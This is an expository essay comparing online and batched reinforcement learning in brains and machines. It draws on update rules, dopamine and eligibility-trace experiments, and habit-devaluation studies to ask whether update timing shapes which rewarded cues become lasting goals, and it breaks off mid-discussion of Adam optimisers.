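# Online and Batched Reinforcement Learning: Which Rewarded Dispositions Become Lasting Values

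## What the question is, and the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. A learner acts, something good or bad follows, and the learner changes so that actions with good results become more likely. The term covers both animal learning and a family of computer algorithms, and the two differ in when the learner changes. An animal's brain changes while the animal is still acting, often after a single event, and it reactivates some earlier experiences during rest and sleep (hippocampal replay). A typical artificial agent gathers many episodes before it changes, and the change is averaged over them. In both cases, many other things accompany the reward, and the learner could come to pursue any of them. Nobody has settled whether the timing of these changes affects which of those things the learner keeps pursuing.

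### The same sweet, once and ten thousand times

The essay *Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme on how reward shapes what a learner values, describes a baby tasting a lollipop for the first time. The sugar touches his taste buds and activates inborn reward circuitry. Suppose the lollipop is red, the baby is sitting in the kitchen, and his father has just walked in. The essay guesses at a crude mechanism, in which the brain strengthens whatever activity differs from the activity a moment before. On that guess, the reward strengthens the reaching, the recognition of a red disc, and quite possibly the response to the father. *Credit assignment* is the process that determines which earlier states, actions or internal computations a reward strengthens. After only this one event, it is unclear whether the child will seek sweetness, red discs, the kitchen or his father.

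Now suppose an artificial agent goes through ten thousand scenes, reaching or not reaching in each, before anything in the agent changes. Half the scenes contain a sweet, and half take place in a kitchen, independently of whether there is a sweet. Every sweet is red and nothing else is. Reaching when there is no sweet brings a penalty as large as the reward for reaching a sweet. Over ten thousand scenes, the kitchen coincides with failure about as often as with success, so on average it gains almost no influence over reaching. The kitchen is an *accidental cue*, a feature that coincides with reward in some episodes by chance. Redness is a *systematic proxy*, a feature that coincides with reward throughout training although the designer cares only about sweets. In ten million more scenes of the same kind, redness and sweets would still always occur together.

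This comparison is a little unfair to the child, because one lollipop against ten thousand scenes is mostly a difference in quantity. A child who gets more lollipops, in gardens and on trains, will also learn that kitchens don't matter. A fairer comparison gives both learners the same number of scenes and varies only when they change, either after every scene or once at the end. Even then, a child who changed after the first lollipop may spend more of the next day in the kitchen, so the two learners would no longer see the same scenes.

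### Two update rules

An agent in a state $s$ takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, which in a machine is a number. Its *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In most modern agents, a neural network computes those probabilities, and learning means adjusting the network's weights, a set of numbers written $\theta$.

*Policy gradient* methods change the policy directly. They make an action more likely if it turned out better than usual and less likely if it turned out worse:

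$$\Delta\theta \;=\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,(R_i-b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

$R_i$ is the reward that followed action $a_i$. The *baseline* $b$ is the reward taken as normal, and the difference $R_i-b$ is the *advantage*. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. $\alpha$ is the step size, and $N$ is the number of experiences used for each change to the weights.

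*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this family of rules under the name REINFORCE, in a form that changes the weights at the end of every trial, so that $N$ is 1. It also works out a case simple enough to apply to the lollipop, in which a single unit reaches with probability $p$ and has one weight for each cue. After a trial in which the unit reaches, the weight of every cue that was present changes by $\alpha(r-b)(1-p)$, and the weights of absent cues stay the same. With $\alpha=0.1$, $p=0.5$, a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0, the weights for redness, the kitchen and the father each increase by 0.05, so one trial does not distinguish between them. Over the ten thousand scenes, the kitchen's gains of 0.05 are offset by about as many losses of 0.05, while the weight for redness only increases.

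*Temporal-difference learning* (TD learning) takes a less direct route. The learner keeps a *value estimate* $V(s)$ for each state, a prediction of the total reward still to come from there, and corrects it at every step:

$$V(s_t)\;\leftarrow\; V(s_t)+\alpha\,\big[\,r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\,\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The bracket is the *reward prediction error*, which is the reward the learner got plus the discounted value of what it now expects, minus what it expected before. Suppose the kitchen doorway has an estimate of 0 and leads to the counter, which has an estimate of 0.5. With $\gamma=0.9$, walking through the door produces an error of 0.45 although no reward has arrived yet, and with $\alpha=0.1$ the doorway's estimate rises to 0.045. Predictions thus spread backwards from the sweet to whatever comes before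 it. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, Jensen (2023) compares this pattern to the activity of dopamine neurons, which shifts in a similar way as an animal learns, but he adds that other researchers have challenged the simple view that dopamine is reward prediction error.

An *eligibility trace* is a fading record of recent activity that marks what a later reward will strengthen. It speeds up the spread of value information back to earlier states. If the trace fades by a tenth at each step, a state the learner left ten steps ago still receives about 35 per cent of the correction. Many algorithms combine value and policy updates, using the value estimate as the baseline for the policy update.

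### Four contrasts that often get run together

Much of the confusion comes from different uses of the word "online". *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) applies it to any agent that interacts with an environment instead of a finished recording, and adds that most such agents still learn from a large store of old experience. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) and other recent work use *streaming* for the stricter arrangement in which the learner handles each experience once and discards it immediately. For comparing brains with machines, an *online update* means a change made during or right after an experience and before the next one. A *batch update* is one change computed from the average over many experiences gathered beforehand.

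A separate distinction concerns whose behaviour produced the experience. *On-policy* data come from the current version of the learner, while *off-policy* data come from an older version or another agent. The same terms also describe what a learner's predictions assume about its future behaviour. Jensen gives an example in which this assumption leads two agents to learn different dispositions from the same environment and rewards. Each agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, earning 50 points at the far end, losing 100 for a fall and losing 1 for any other step. It moves at random 30 per cent of the time. Q-learning, a variant of TD learning, estimates the worth of each action by assuming that only the best actions will follow, and it learns to walk along the edge. SARSA, its on-policy counterpart, takes its future random moves into account and learns to keep its distance.

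A learner can also process its experiences in the order they occurred or shuffle them first, and it can make a large update on one experience or a small update on each of many. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed step size does not determine how large an update is in practice, because the same change in the weights can alter a network's output a lot or hardly at all. They instead choose each step to remove a set fraction of the current prediction error, and that fraction measures the size of the update. If each step removes 1 per cent of the error, the learner needs about 69 repetitions to halve it, whereas a step that removes 100 per cent replaces the old estimate after one experience.

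Algorithms combine the four as their designers please:

| | When it changes | Whose behaviour | Order | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 1992 form | After each trial or episode | Its own, current | As lived | One per trial |
| PPO | After a batch | Its own, at most one batch old | Shuffled | Many per batch, with a limit |
| DQN | Between actions, from stored experience | Mostly older versions of itself | Random draws | Many small ones |
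| Brain | During behaviour, and again at rest | Its own, past and present, and other individuals' | As lived, then selected replay | Small, sometimes one large |

REINFORCE, in the first row, can also be used as a batch method. Jensen presents it with an average over $N$ episodes, which leaves the rule unchanged.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used policy gradient method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). Several copies of the agent collect data in parallel using the current policy, and the algorithm then makes multiple passes over that data in small portions. The pseudocode in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reshuffles the batch before each pass. People usually count PPO as on-policy, but after the first small update the policy differs slightly from the one that collected the data. Schulman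 and colleagues therefore remove the incentive to push an action's probability more than about 20 per cent above or below its old level. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit. Without it, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task.

DQN (deep Q-network), described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), has features of both sides of the first contrast. It adjusts its weights between one action and the next, like an online learner, but it computes each adjustment from 32 experiences drawn at random from the last million frames. Learning repeatedly from stored experiences in this way is called *experience replay*.

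A researcher who compares a brain with PPO therefore changes all four things at once, along with everything else that differs between a brain and a program. If the two end up with different goals, the researcher cannot tell from the comparison alone which difference was responsible.

### Telling habits, goals and values apart

A *disposition* is a learned tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations. A *habit* is a disposition that a situation triggers and that persists even when its outcome is no longer wanted. A *goal* is a disposition to bring about an outcome, using different means as circumstances change. A *value* is a goal that stays stable across situations and further learning. This sense of "value" is unrelated to the number $V(s)$. All of these can produce the same visible behavior, such as the child reaching for the lollipop.

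Researchers can distinguish a habit from a goal-directed action by making the outcome less valuable and seeing whether the animal still acts to get it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) taught 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some had two days on the final training schedule and others seven. Before the test, each mouse had free access to one flavour for 45 minutes. It then had ten minutes with the lever but no drink, so that it could not learn anything new about the drink from pressing. The briefly trained mice pressed less if they had just drunk their fill of the flavour they had worked for, while the overtrained mice pressed about as much either way. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region on which habits depend, the overtrained mice became sensitive to the drink's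 value again, which suggests that the habit had not erased the goal.

The devaluation test can mislead if the outcome keeps some of its appeal, because a person who still wants it will seem to be acting from habit. In humans, Tricomi and colleagues found the same shift toward habit with longer training, but three later studies failed to reproduce it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, replaced the food in those experiments with money and made the devalued outcome cost the participant something. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day did. Most students stayed goal-directed, and the habit-like responses clustered among those for whom the devaluation had worked poorly. So before claiming that a learning schedule produces habits, researchers need to check that the outcome had lost its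 value for each participant.

Devaluation also does not show *which* goal the learner has. A child who turns away from lollipops after eating six of them has a goal, but it could concern sweetness, lollipops or red things that have a taste. To find out, one has to separate cues that used to go together, for example by offering a green lollipop and a red brick and seeing which one the child reaches for. Testing an agent on more scenes like the ten thousand above could not show whether it seeks sweets or red things.

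Values need a third test, further training under changed conditions. One version is already standard in habit research. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes it as reversing the rule so that responding prevents the reward. Manusky and colleagues ran it on mice for an hour. A drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others, so they got fewer drinks, and they still pressed more the next day. Their pressing resisted new experience, at least for an hour, but it does not qualify as a value, because a value also needs a goal and the same mice had pressed for a drink they no longer wanted. Even when a goal does persist, training may not have failed to wear it down, since a learner with enough foresight might avoid the experiences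 that would change it.

### Two expectations

On one view, the update schedule is an engineering detail. Williams proved that his trial-by-trial rule moves the weights, on average, in a direction that increases expected reward. Jensen makes a similar point about TD learning: over many small steps, the updates from single experiences average out to the expected update. Given the same set of experiences, online and batch learners differ only in that an online learner computes each step from slightly shifted weights, while a batch learner computes them all from the same weights. Halving the step size shrinks the gap between the two to roughly a quarter. What the learner ends up pursuing should then depend on the rewards and the mix of experiences, and hardly at all on when the weights changed.

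The history of the field fits this view. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), the founding algorithms learned from each experience as it arrived, and researchers moved to stored and batched data because experience is hard to collect and storing it allows reuse, and because neural networks were unstable without such data. Neither reason concerns goals. Sharifnassab and colleagues report that their streaming agents now often perform as well as batch and replay methods, but performance is weak evidence of an agent's goals, since an agent that seeks red and an agent that seeks sweets earn identical scores as long as every sweet is red.

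On the other view, the schedule helps decide which values form, because real learners do not meet that argument's conditions. Their steps are not always small, and their experiences are not fixed. Jensen illustrates this with a grid that has one goal worth 20 points and another worth 50. A learner that never explores at random can settle on the 20-point goal and miss the other. Jensen used the largest step size, at which each experience completely replaces the old estimate, because learners explore more with smaller steps and the effect is less reliable. Step size here influences which goal the agent ends up pursuing by changing what it experiences next. This is *path dependence*, meaning that the final dispositions depend on the order of experiences as well as their overall mix. *Shard Theory* predicts much the same for children and machines, with early dispositions steering the learner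 towards rewards that strengthen them. The essay also says that the theory as a whole will probably not prove correct.

The two views disagree over how much a single experience changes the learner and how much that change affects what the learner experiences next. If both effects are small, the first view is nearly provable. It is harder to defend for a toddler who can crawl back to the kitchen and so influence what happens next. The second view is easier to believe about accidental cues than about systematic proxies such as red for sweet, which coincided in every scene, whatever the order. Both views concern learners that stop short of the limit. They therefore set aside, by assumption, the argument that with enough training and exploration every disposition except the pursuit of reward itself would at some point earn less and die out.

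## How a single reward changes a brain during behaviour

When a child reaches for sugar, the taste comes perhaps a second after the nerve impulses that drove the reach. Each impulse lasted only a few thousandths of a second, so the reward can strengthen the connections that took part only if they keep some mark of having been active. This mark is called the eligibility trace, and how long it lasts limits which connections a single reward can strengthen.

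### From activity to a changed synapse

Neurons pass signals to one another at synapses, and lasting memories depend on changes in the strength of those synapses. In the older account, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. *Three-factor learning* adds a condition. Joint activity only sets the trace, and the synapse changes if a third signal, often a burst of dopamine, arrives before the trace has faded. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write the rule in two steps. In slightly rearranged form, for a synapse of strength $w$ with trace $e$, it is:

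$$\frac{de}{dt}=f(x)\,g(y)-\frac{e}{\tau},\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=\eta\,e\,M(t)$$

Here $x$ is the activity of the sending neuron, $y$ is the state of the receiving one, and $\tau$ sets how long the trace lasts. The synapse's strength changes by the product of the learning rate $\eta$, the trace, and the third signal $M$. In models of reward learning, $M$ is the reward prediction error, so a fully expected reward leaves synapses unchanged, and a smaller reward than expected weakens those that carry a trace.

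Suppose joint activity sets the trace to 1, $\tau$ is one second and the learning rate is 0.1. A brief dopamine pulse of size 1 strengthens the synapse by 0.037 if it comes one second after the activity, but by only 0.002 if it comes four seconds after.

Dopamine neurons branch over large regions, so one burst reaches many synapses at once. In the simplest version of the rule, $M$ is the same for all of them, so the traces determine which synapses get credit. In the lollipop example, neurons responding to the red disc, the kitchen and the father could all have left fresh traces, and all would get credit.

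A longer trace makes this worse by giving earlier failures more credit. Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who grasps at a milk bottle three times and succeeds on the third try. If the attempts are a second apart and the trace lasts about a second, the two failures get 14 and 37 per cent as much credit as the success. With a ten-second trace, they get 82 and 90 per cent. A very short trace would fade before the milk arrived, so no attempt would get credit. Theorists therefore expected traces for simple actions to last about 0.2 to 2 seconds.

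Yagishita and colleagues, in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014), found a window of about that length in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. They used light to stimulate the inputs to single dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit, and separately to make dopamine fibres fire. Spines grew only if dopamine came 0.3 to 2 seconds after the input. They traced this limit to an enzyme that rapidly breaks down a messenger molecule in the neuron's thin branches, so the next step in the chemical chain can happen only briefly.

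The input in this experiment lasted about a second, and researchers disagree about whether dopamine that came after it ended still caused growth. Gerstner and colleagues measure the delay from the end of the input and still find growth when dopamine came a second later. Shindou, Shindou and colleagues (2018), in *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*, read the same work as showing no growth once the input had stopped, which would leave the trace unproven. In their own experiment, they released dopamine with a flash of ultraviolet light, which strengthened only synapses that had been active two seconds before. Without dopamine, the same activity weakened the synapses by about a third.

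Other regions and other chemical signals have their own windows:

| Change | Signal | Worked | Did not work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum, stronger | Dopamine | From during the input to 1 s after it | 4 s after | Gerstner and colleagues, on the 2014 experiment |
| Striatum, stronger | Dopamine | 2 s after | Earlier or later | Shindou and colleagues |
| Cortex, stronger | Noradrenaline | Up to 5 s after | 10 s after | Gerstner and colleagues |
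| Cortex, weaker | Serotonin | Up to 2.5 s after | 5 s after | Gerstner and colleagues |
| Hippocampus, stronger | Dopamine | Up to 1 min after | 30 min after | Gerstner and colleagues |

These experiments are good evidence about timing. Because Yagishita's group measured the spines after 15 rounds of stimulation and Shindou's group used 60 pairings, they are weak evidence about single events. To find out whether one reward is enough, researchers have to look at behaviour, or at neurons in a moving animal.

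### What one event can teach, and what it gives credit to

In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, Lehmann, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested people on a sequence of choices with one reward at the end. At each step, participants saw a picture, heard a sound or saw a pattern at some position on the screen, then pressed one of two buttons. Unknown to them, any three presses in the first round led to the goal. The program then treated the buttons they had pressed as the correct ones from then on.

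In the second round, participants met the cue that had been two steps from the goal. A temporal-difference learner without an eligibility trace would choose at random there, because a single reward would have changed only its estimate for the step right next to the goal. Participants repeated their earlier choice 85 per cent of the time. In a control experiment with no reward between the two encounters, they repeated it 56 per cent of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance, so a general tendency to repeat choices does not explain the result. Participants' pupils also widened more at the cue after the reward than before it.

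The best-fitting trace lasted about ten seconds, or two to three decisions. Lehmann and colleagues did not vary the pace of decisions enough to tell whether the trace fades with time or with the number of decisions. Tartaglia, Clarke and Herzog (2017), in *What to Choose Next?*, had found that it faded with the number of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a chemical at the synapse that simply decays over time. A more recent study of how people learn sequences of events, *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, also attributed most of the learning to traces. Its estimates of how long the trace lasts ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 (no trace) to 1 (a very long-lasting trace).

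Lehmann and colleagues showed that one reward can change how people later make a choice that came two steps before it. A lingering trace of the choice could explain this, but they acknowledge that a person who remembered the first round and went back over it would behave the same way. Their result doesn't show whether a trace or a stored memory caused the change.

The participants' first choices were also arbitrary, since either button would have worked. One reward made them prefer the button they had happened to press, and the program then made that button the correct one. In an environment that doesn't make the learner's preference correct, the same learning produces something like the superstitious behaviour of pigeons. The experiment can't show how people would divide credit between several cues, because each step had only one.

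In the hippocampus, a region needed for memory of places and events, a single event can be credited to things that cannot have caused it. Some neurons there fire only when the animal is in a particular spot, called the neuron's place field. Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, recorded from neurons with no place field while mice ran laps on a treadmill. Occasionally a neuron produced a plateau potential, a long, calcium-driven electrical discharge, and on later laps it fired around the place where that had happened. Fields that arose naturally took an average of 1.4 laps with a plateau to form, so many needed just one.

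The inputs that grew stronger had arrived seconds before or after the plateau, and many had played no part in making the neuron fire. Mice that ran faster during the lap with the plateau ended up with wider place fields, which fits a rule that covers a fixed stretch of time. In brain slices, five pairings of an input with a simultaneous plateau roughly tripled the synapse's strength. The effect was still detectable when the input came almost four seconds before the plateau or more than two seconds after it.

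*Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* later reported that place fields appeared just as abruptly during ordinary learning. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (Milstein, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that the same process can reshape an existing field, so one event can revise old learning as well as add to it. A place field is part of a map, though, and a mouse can know where something is without wanting it. Bittner and colleagues only speculate that rewards, punishments or unfamiliar events help to trigger the plateaus.

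Taste aversion is the classic case of learning from one event, and most of the cues present get no credit. A rat that drinks something with a new flavour and falls ill hours later will often refuse that flavour from then on, though the gap is too long for a ten-second trace to bridge. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a click at every lick. Some rats then became ill from X-rays or a drug, and others got an electric shock. When the researchers tested the cues separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste but drank plain water with the light and click, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

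Both groups of rats had experienced the taste, the light and the click together, so they could not have learned from the pairings alone which one to blame. Their choice came from a bias they already had. The same must be true to some degree of a child with a lollipop. If inborn biases already favour taste over wallpaper, one reward can teach something fairly specific, and the child does not need ten thousand scenes to rule out the kitchen as the cause of the reward. Such a bias can still be wrong, as when someone catches a stomach virus and goes off the last new dish they ate.

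### Why a few rewards can teach as much as many

The learning rate $\eta$ in the three-factor rule is higher when rewards are further apart. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone, followed it with a drop of sugar water, and counted how many pairings it took before the mice licked at the tone in anticipation. It took 94 pairings with a minute between trials and 8.8 with ten minutes. Both groups needed roughly an hour and a half of training, even though the second group received about a tenth as many rewards.

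The rule held for gaps of 30 to 600 seconds between rewards. When the gap was ten times as long, the mice learned in a tenth as many trials. The rule also held for the dopamine response to the tone, and for tones that predicted shocks. It failed when rewards were an hour apart. The mice then took 3.6 trials to learn, more than the 1.3 the trend predicted.

Burke and colleagues tested several more ordinary explanations one at a time. Mice that got six rewards a day but only a minute apart learned as slowly per reward as the mice that got fifty, which rules out fullness and the number of nights' sleep per reward. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes made little difference. In another group, the tone came every minute but sugar followed only half the time. These mice needed about 45 rewards to learn, compared with 94 for the others, so the time between rewards mattered, not the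 time between tones. When the researchers added unannounced drops of chocolate milk to the ten-minute gaps, learning slowed only slightly, to 12 trials. It should have taken about 27 if the mice had treated all rewards alike, so they apparently tracked each kind of reward mostly separately.

Burke's group explains this with a model it had proposed earlier, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency of causal relations). A standard temporal-difference learner works forwards: given this cue, how much reward will follow? In ANCCR the brain works backwards from each reward to what preceded it and then converts the answer with Bayes' rule:

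$$p(r\mid c)=p(c\mid r)\,\frac{p(r)}{p(c)}$$

Suppose a light precedes half of all rewards but flashes ten times as often as rewards arrive. Looking back from a reward, the light seems a decent candidate, because the probability that it came first is 0.5. Multiplying this by one tenth, the ratio of rewards to flashes, gives the probability that a reward follows a flash, which is only 0.05. The conversion discounts anything that is around all the time, such as the kitchen.

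The conversion makes sense only if the background rates and $p(c\mid r)$ cover the same stretch of the past. The brain updates the background rates continuously but updates $p(c\mid r)$ only when a reward arrives, so each reward has to count for more in proportion to how rare rewards are, as it did in the mice. If rewards become ten times rarer, for example, each one has to count for ten times as much.

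The prediction-error account has strong support, so not everyone will accept this as the end of it. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* summarises the evidence, which includes recordings of dopamine neurons and experiments that switch those neurons on and off. In Burke's comparison, the best standard temporal-difference model fitted the mouse data very poorly. A version whose learning rate the researchers scaled by hand came much closer, though ANCCR was still statistically favoured over it by about 15 to 1. Burke and colleagues are right to call the scaling ad hoc, but such adjustments are sometimes justified later.

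Their second argument is that dopamine takes too long to start dipping when an expected reward fails to come. In the prediction-error account, the dip should appear once a cue raises the expectation of reward. In mice rewarded half the time, the dopamine response to the cue appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip appeared only after 107. Burke and colleagues grant that a modified prediction-error model might allow for this delay.

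Qian and colleagues found evidence for the other side when they gave animals extra rewards to weaken what they had learned about a cue. Unannounced extra rewards weakened it more than extra rewards that had their own cue, as expected of a forward-looking learner. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues in response that animals may group together cues that lead to the same reward. If so, every announced reward still follows a cue from the group, which protects the original association. This explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption to save the retrospective model, much as the scaled learning rate does for the forward-looking one.

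A third possibility is that the mice replayed each rewarded trial during the long gaps, so that six real trials had the effect of sixty. Burke and colleagues doubt this because irrelevant tones every minute, which should have competed for replay, did not slow learning. They concede that replay that favours rewarded events would be hard to distinguish from their own model.

Whichever account of the mechanism is right, the size of an online update in these animals depended on how rare the reward was. A feature that has a 50 per cent chance of being present at each reward will typically appear at 45 to 55 per cent of 94 rewards, but it could easily appear at anywhere from a third to two thirds of nine. An animal that learns from nine large updates therefore has far less chance to average out accidental cues than one that learns from 94 smaller ones. Burke's mice had only one useful cue to learn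 about, so the experiment did not test this.

### When repetition makes a habit

A mouse that licks at a tone expects something, but the licking doesn't show whether it would still lick if it no longer wanted sugar. Researchers designed the devaluation test to answer that kind of question, using taste aversion. Around 1980 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, made them ill after they ate that food. Back at the lever, with no food on offer, the rats pressed less, which showed they had learned that pressing produced that food.

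Adams then varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food had lost its appeal, whereas rats that had made 500 kept pressing. Overtraining had turned a goal-directed action into a habit, although the reward and the lever had stayed the same.

The reward schedule matters too. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses ten times as fast gets ten times as much. On an interval schedule, a press brings food only after some time has passed since the last reward. If that wait averages a minute, a rat that speeds up from one press every ten seconds to one every second gets only about 15 per cent more food. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that, after a similar amount of training, ratio-trained rats still cared about the food's value, while interval-trained rats did not.

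To explain both results, Dickinson proposes that an animal acts for a goal as long as it experiences a link between how much it does and how much it gets. Interval schedules make that link weak from the start. Long training hides it, because a practised rat presses so steadily that it no longer finds out what would happen if it pressed less. On this account, whether the animal acts from a goal or a habit depends on a pattern across many events, not on any single reward.

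Dopamine's role is less clear. In three experiments with rats, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* found that cues paired with artificial dopamine bursts did not gain value of their own, as they would if a burst simply added value to whatever came before it. That process should build something close to a habit. The rats instead linked each cue with the event that followed it. An animal needs this kind of knowledge to stop acting when it no longer wants the event, so dopamine may support goal-directed behaviour as well as habits.

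*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures to produce habits in people through extended training. One possible reason is incomplete devaluation, which Vázquez-Millán and colleagues guarded against. Some researchers instead think people form habits so quickly that even the briefly trained groups are already as habitual as they will become, but most of the students in that experiment stayed goal-directed, which counts against this explanation. Molinero and colleagues used a different test, reversing the rule, and found that it also fails to detect habits in people.

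Time pressure has been better at revealing habits. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people practised one set of responses far more than another, then had to switch between them. Those with the most practice leaned towards the familiar set if they answered within about half a second to a second. The bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds. This suggests that the habit does form, but people override it when they have a moment to think. A laboratory test with unlimited time will therefore miss habits that could still matter when someone is in a hurry.

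None of the one-event experiments with people or place fields included a devaluation test. Lehmann's participants repeated a choice after one reward, but the experiment did not test whether they would still have repeated it after losing interest in the goal.

### Models that learn as they go

The standard way to train a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself and so carries information forward in time, is to store a whole sequence and then work through it backwards. A brain can't easily do that during behaviour. The method also uses the exact strengths of other connections further along to change each connection, and there is no obvious way for a real synapse to get that information. In *Local online learning in recurrent networks with random feedback*, Murray (2019) avoided working backwards by making each change depend only on an error signal and the activity of the two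 neurons that the connection joins. Sending the error signal back through fixed random connections removed the need for exact strengths. In Murray's tasks, the network still received its errors at the output.

*Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* (Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues, 2025) replaced that detailed correction with a single reward prediction error, broadcast to the whole network as dopamine might be. In the task, a reward followed a cue by a second and a half. The network changed at every half-second step, without stored episodes or an eligibility trace. After 1,000 trials, it had learned to expect the reward in the interval after the cue, and did so clearly better than a network whose internal connections stayed fixed. Random feedback worked because the connections that read out the prediction gradually aligned with it. It worked at least as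 well when the researchers allowed only positive connection strengths, as many real connections require.

A brain-like network can learn online without keeping a record of its past, but it learns slowly. Mice in Burke's experiment needed between 4 and 176 pairings to learn about a tone. Without a trace, credit has to move back from the reward gradually, over many repetitions. The errors also grew when the researchers lengthened the delay.

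The network also does not act, so it has no habits or goals to test. It outputs only the amount of reward to expect, with no record of what the reward is. If the sugar water became repulsive, the value estimate for the cue would stay high until the network was trained on the cue together with the bad outcome. By contrast, Adams's briefly trained rats pressed the lever less without ever having pressed it for food that made them ill.

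## What averaging over many episodes removes and what it leaves

In a batch update, an accidental cue's chance gains and losses mostly cancel. They can also cancel in an online learner, because later updates undo earlier ones. A small example shows that these two kinds of cancelling are more alike than they seem.

### Three cues

In each episode a learner either approaches or holds back. Cue A, the one the designer cares about, is present in half the episodes. Cue B is present in half of them independently of A, and cue C is present exactly when A is, which makes B an accidental cue and C a systematic proxy. Approaching pays 1 with A and 0 without it. Holding back always pays 0.5, which is also the baseline. The policy is logistic, meaning that the learner adds up the weights $w$ of the cues that are present and approaches with probability

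$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum w}}$$

All weights start at 0, so at first the learner approaches half the time.

Under Williams's rule, an approach changes the weight of every cue that is present by $s\,(r-0.5)(1-p)$, where $s$ is the step size. Holding back earns exactly the baseline and changes nothing. Suppose all three cues are present in the first episode and the learner happens to approach. Each weight rises by $s\times0.5\times0.5=0.25s$, and B now looks as good as A. An approach without A lowers the weight of whatever is present by the same amount. At the starting probabilities, this gives:

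| Cue | Episodes that raise its weight | Episodes that lower it | Mean change per episode | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 4 | None | 0.0625s | 0.108s |
| B | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 | 0 | 0.125s |
| C | 1 in 4 | None | 0.0625s | 0.108s |

Averaging over a batch of 64 episodes leaves A's gain at 0.0625s but shrinks the standard deviation of B's change by a factor of $\sqrt{64}=8$, to 0.0156s, which is a quarter of A's gain.

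If another learner instead makes 64 single updates, each with a step of $s/64$, A gains $0.0625s$ in total and B drifts by about $8\times0.125s/64=0.0156s$, so the ratio is again four. The ratio is $\sqrt{N}/2$ with or without batching, so the protection against B comes from the number of episodes $N$ rather than from batching alone. The ratio is 1.5 after nine episodes and 4.8 after 94, the numbers of rewards that Burke's two groups of mice needed.

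A ratio of four is a smaller margin than it seems, because a real network can pick up on thousands of features. Among a thousand cues like B, the one most favored by chance would typically gain more than half as much weight as A over those 64 episodes.

Every update that changes A's weight changes C's by the same amount, so the two weights stay equal regardless of the number of episodes, their order or the batch size. If training raises both weights to 2 and leaves B's near 0, the learner approaches 98 per cent of the time when A and C are both present, and 88 per cent of the time when only C is present.

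### Where the equality fails

*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) calls an algorithm batch size-invariant if adjusting its other settings can largely make up for a change in batch size. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps along the gradient computed from a sample of the data, has this property up to a critical batch size, at which the gradient's signal is about as large as its noise. Below that size, a single step is mostly noise and hardly affects the next gradient's direction.

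The argument holds only if the steps are small. With $s=4$ and single updates, one lucky approach raises all three weights to 1. The learner then approaches 95 per cent of the time when all three cues are present, so the next success adds only about 0.1 to each weight, a tenth as much as the first. It also approaches B alone 73 per cent of the time. The first episode therefore has far more influence than it would in an average, where every episode counts equally. The changed policy also alters what the learner experiences next.

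Optimisers that rescale each step cause a less obvious failure. Adam, the usual choice for large networks, keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient for each weight and another, $v_i$, of its square. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, write the general form of such rules as

$$\Delta\theta_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{(v_i+\epsilon)^{q}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The rescaling gives relatively larger steps to weights whose gradients have been small. Adam corresponds to $q=1/2$, and $q=0$ removes the rescaling.

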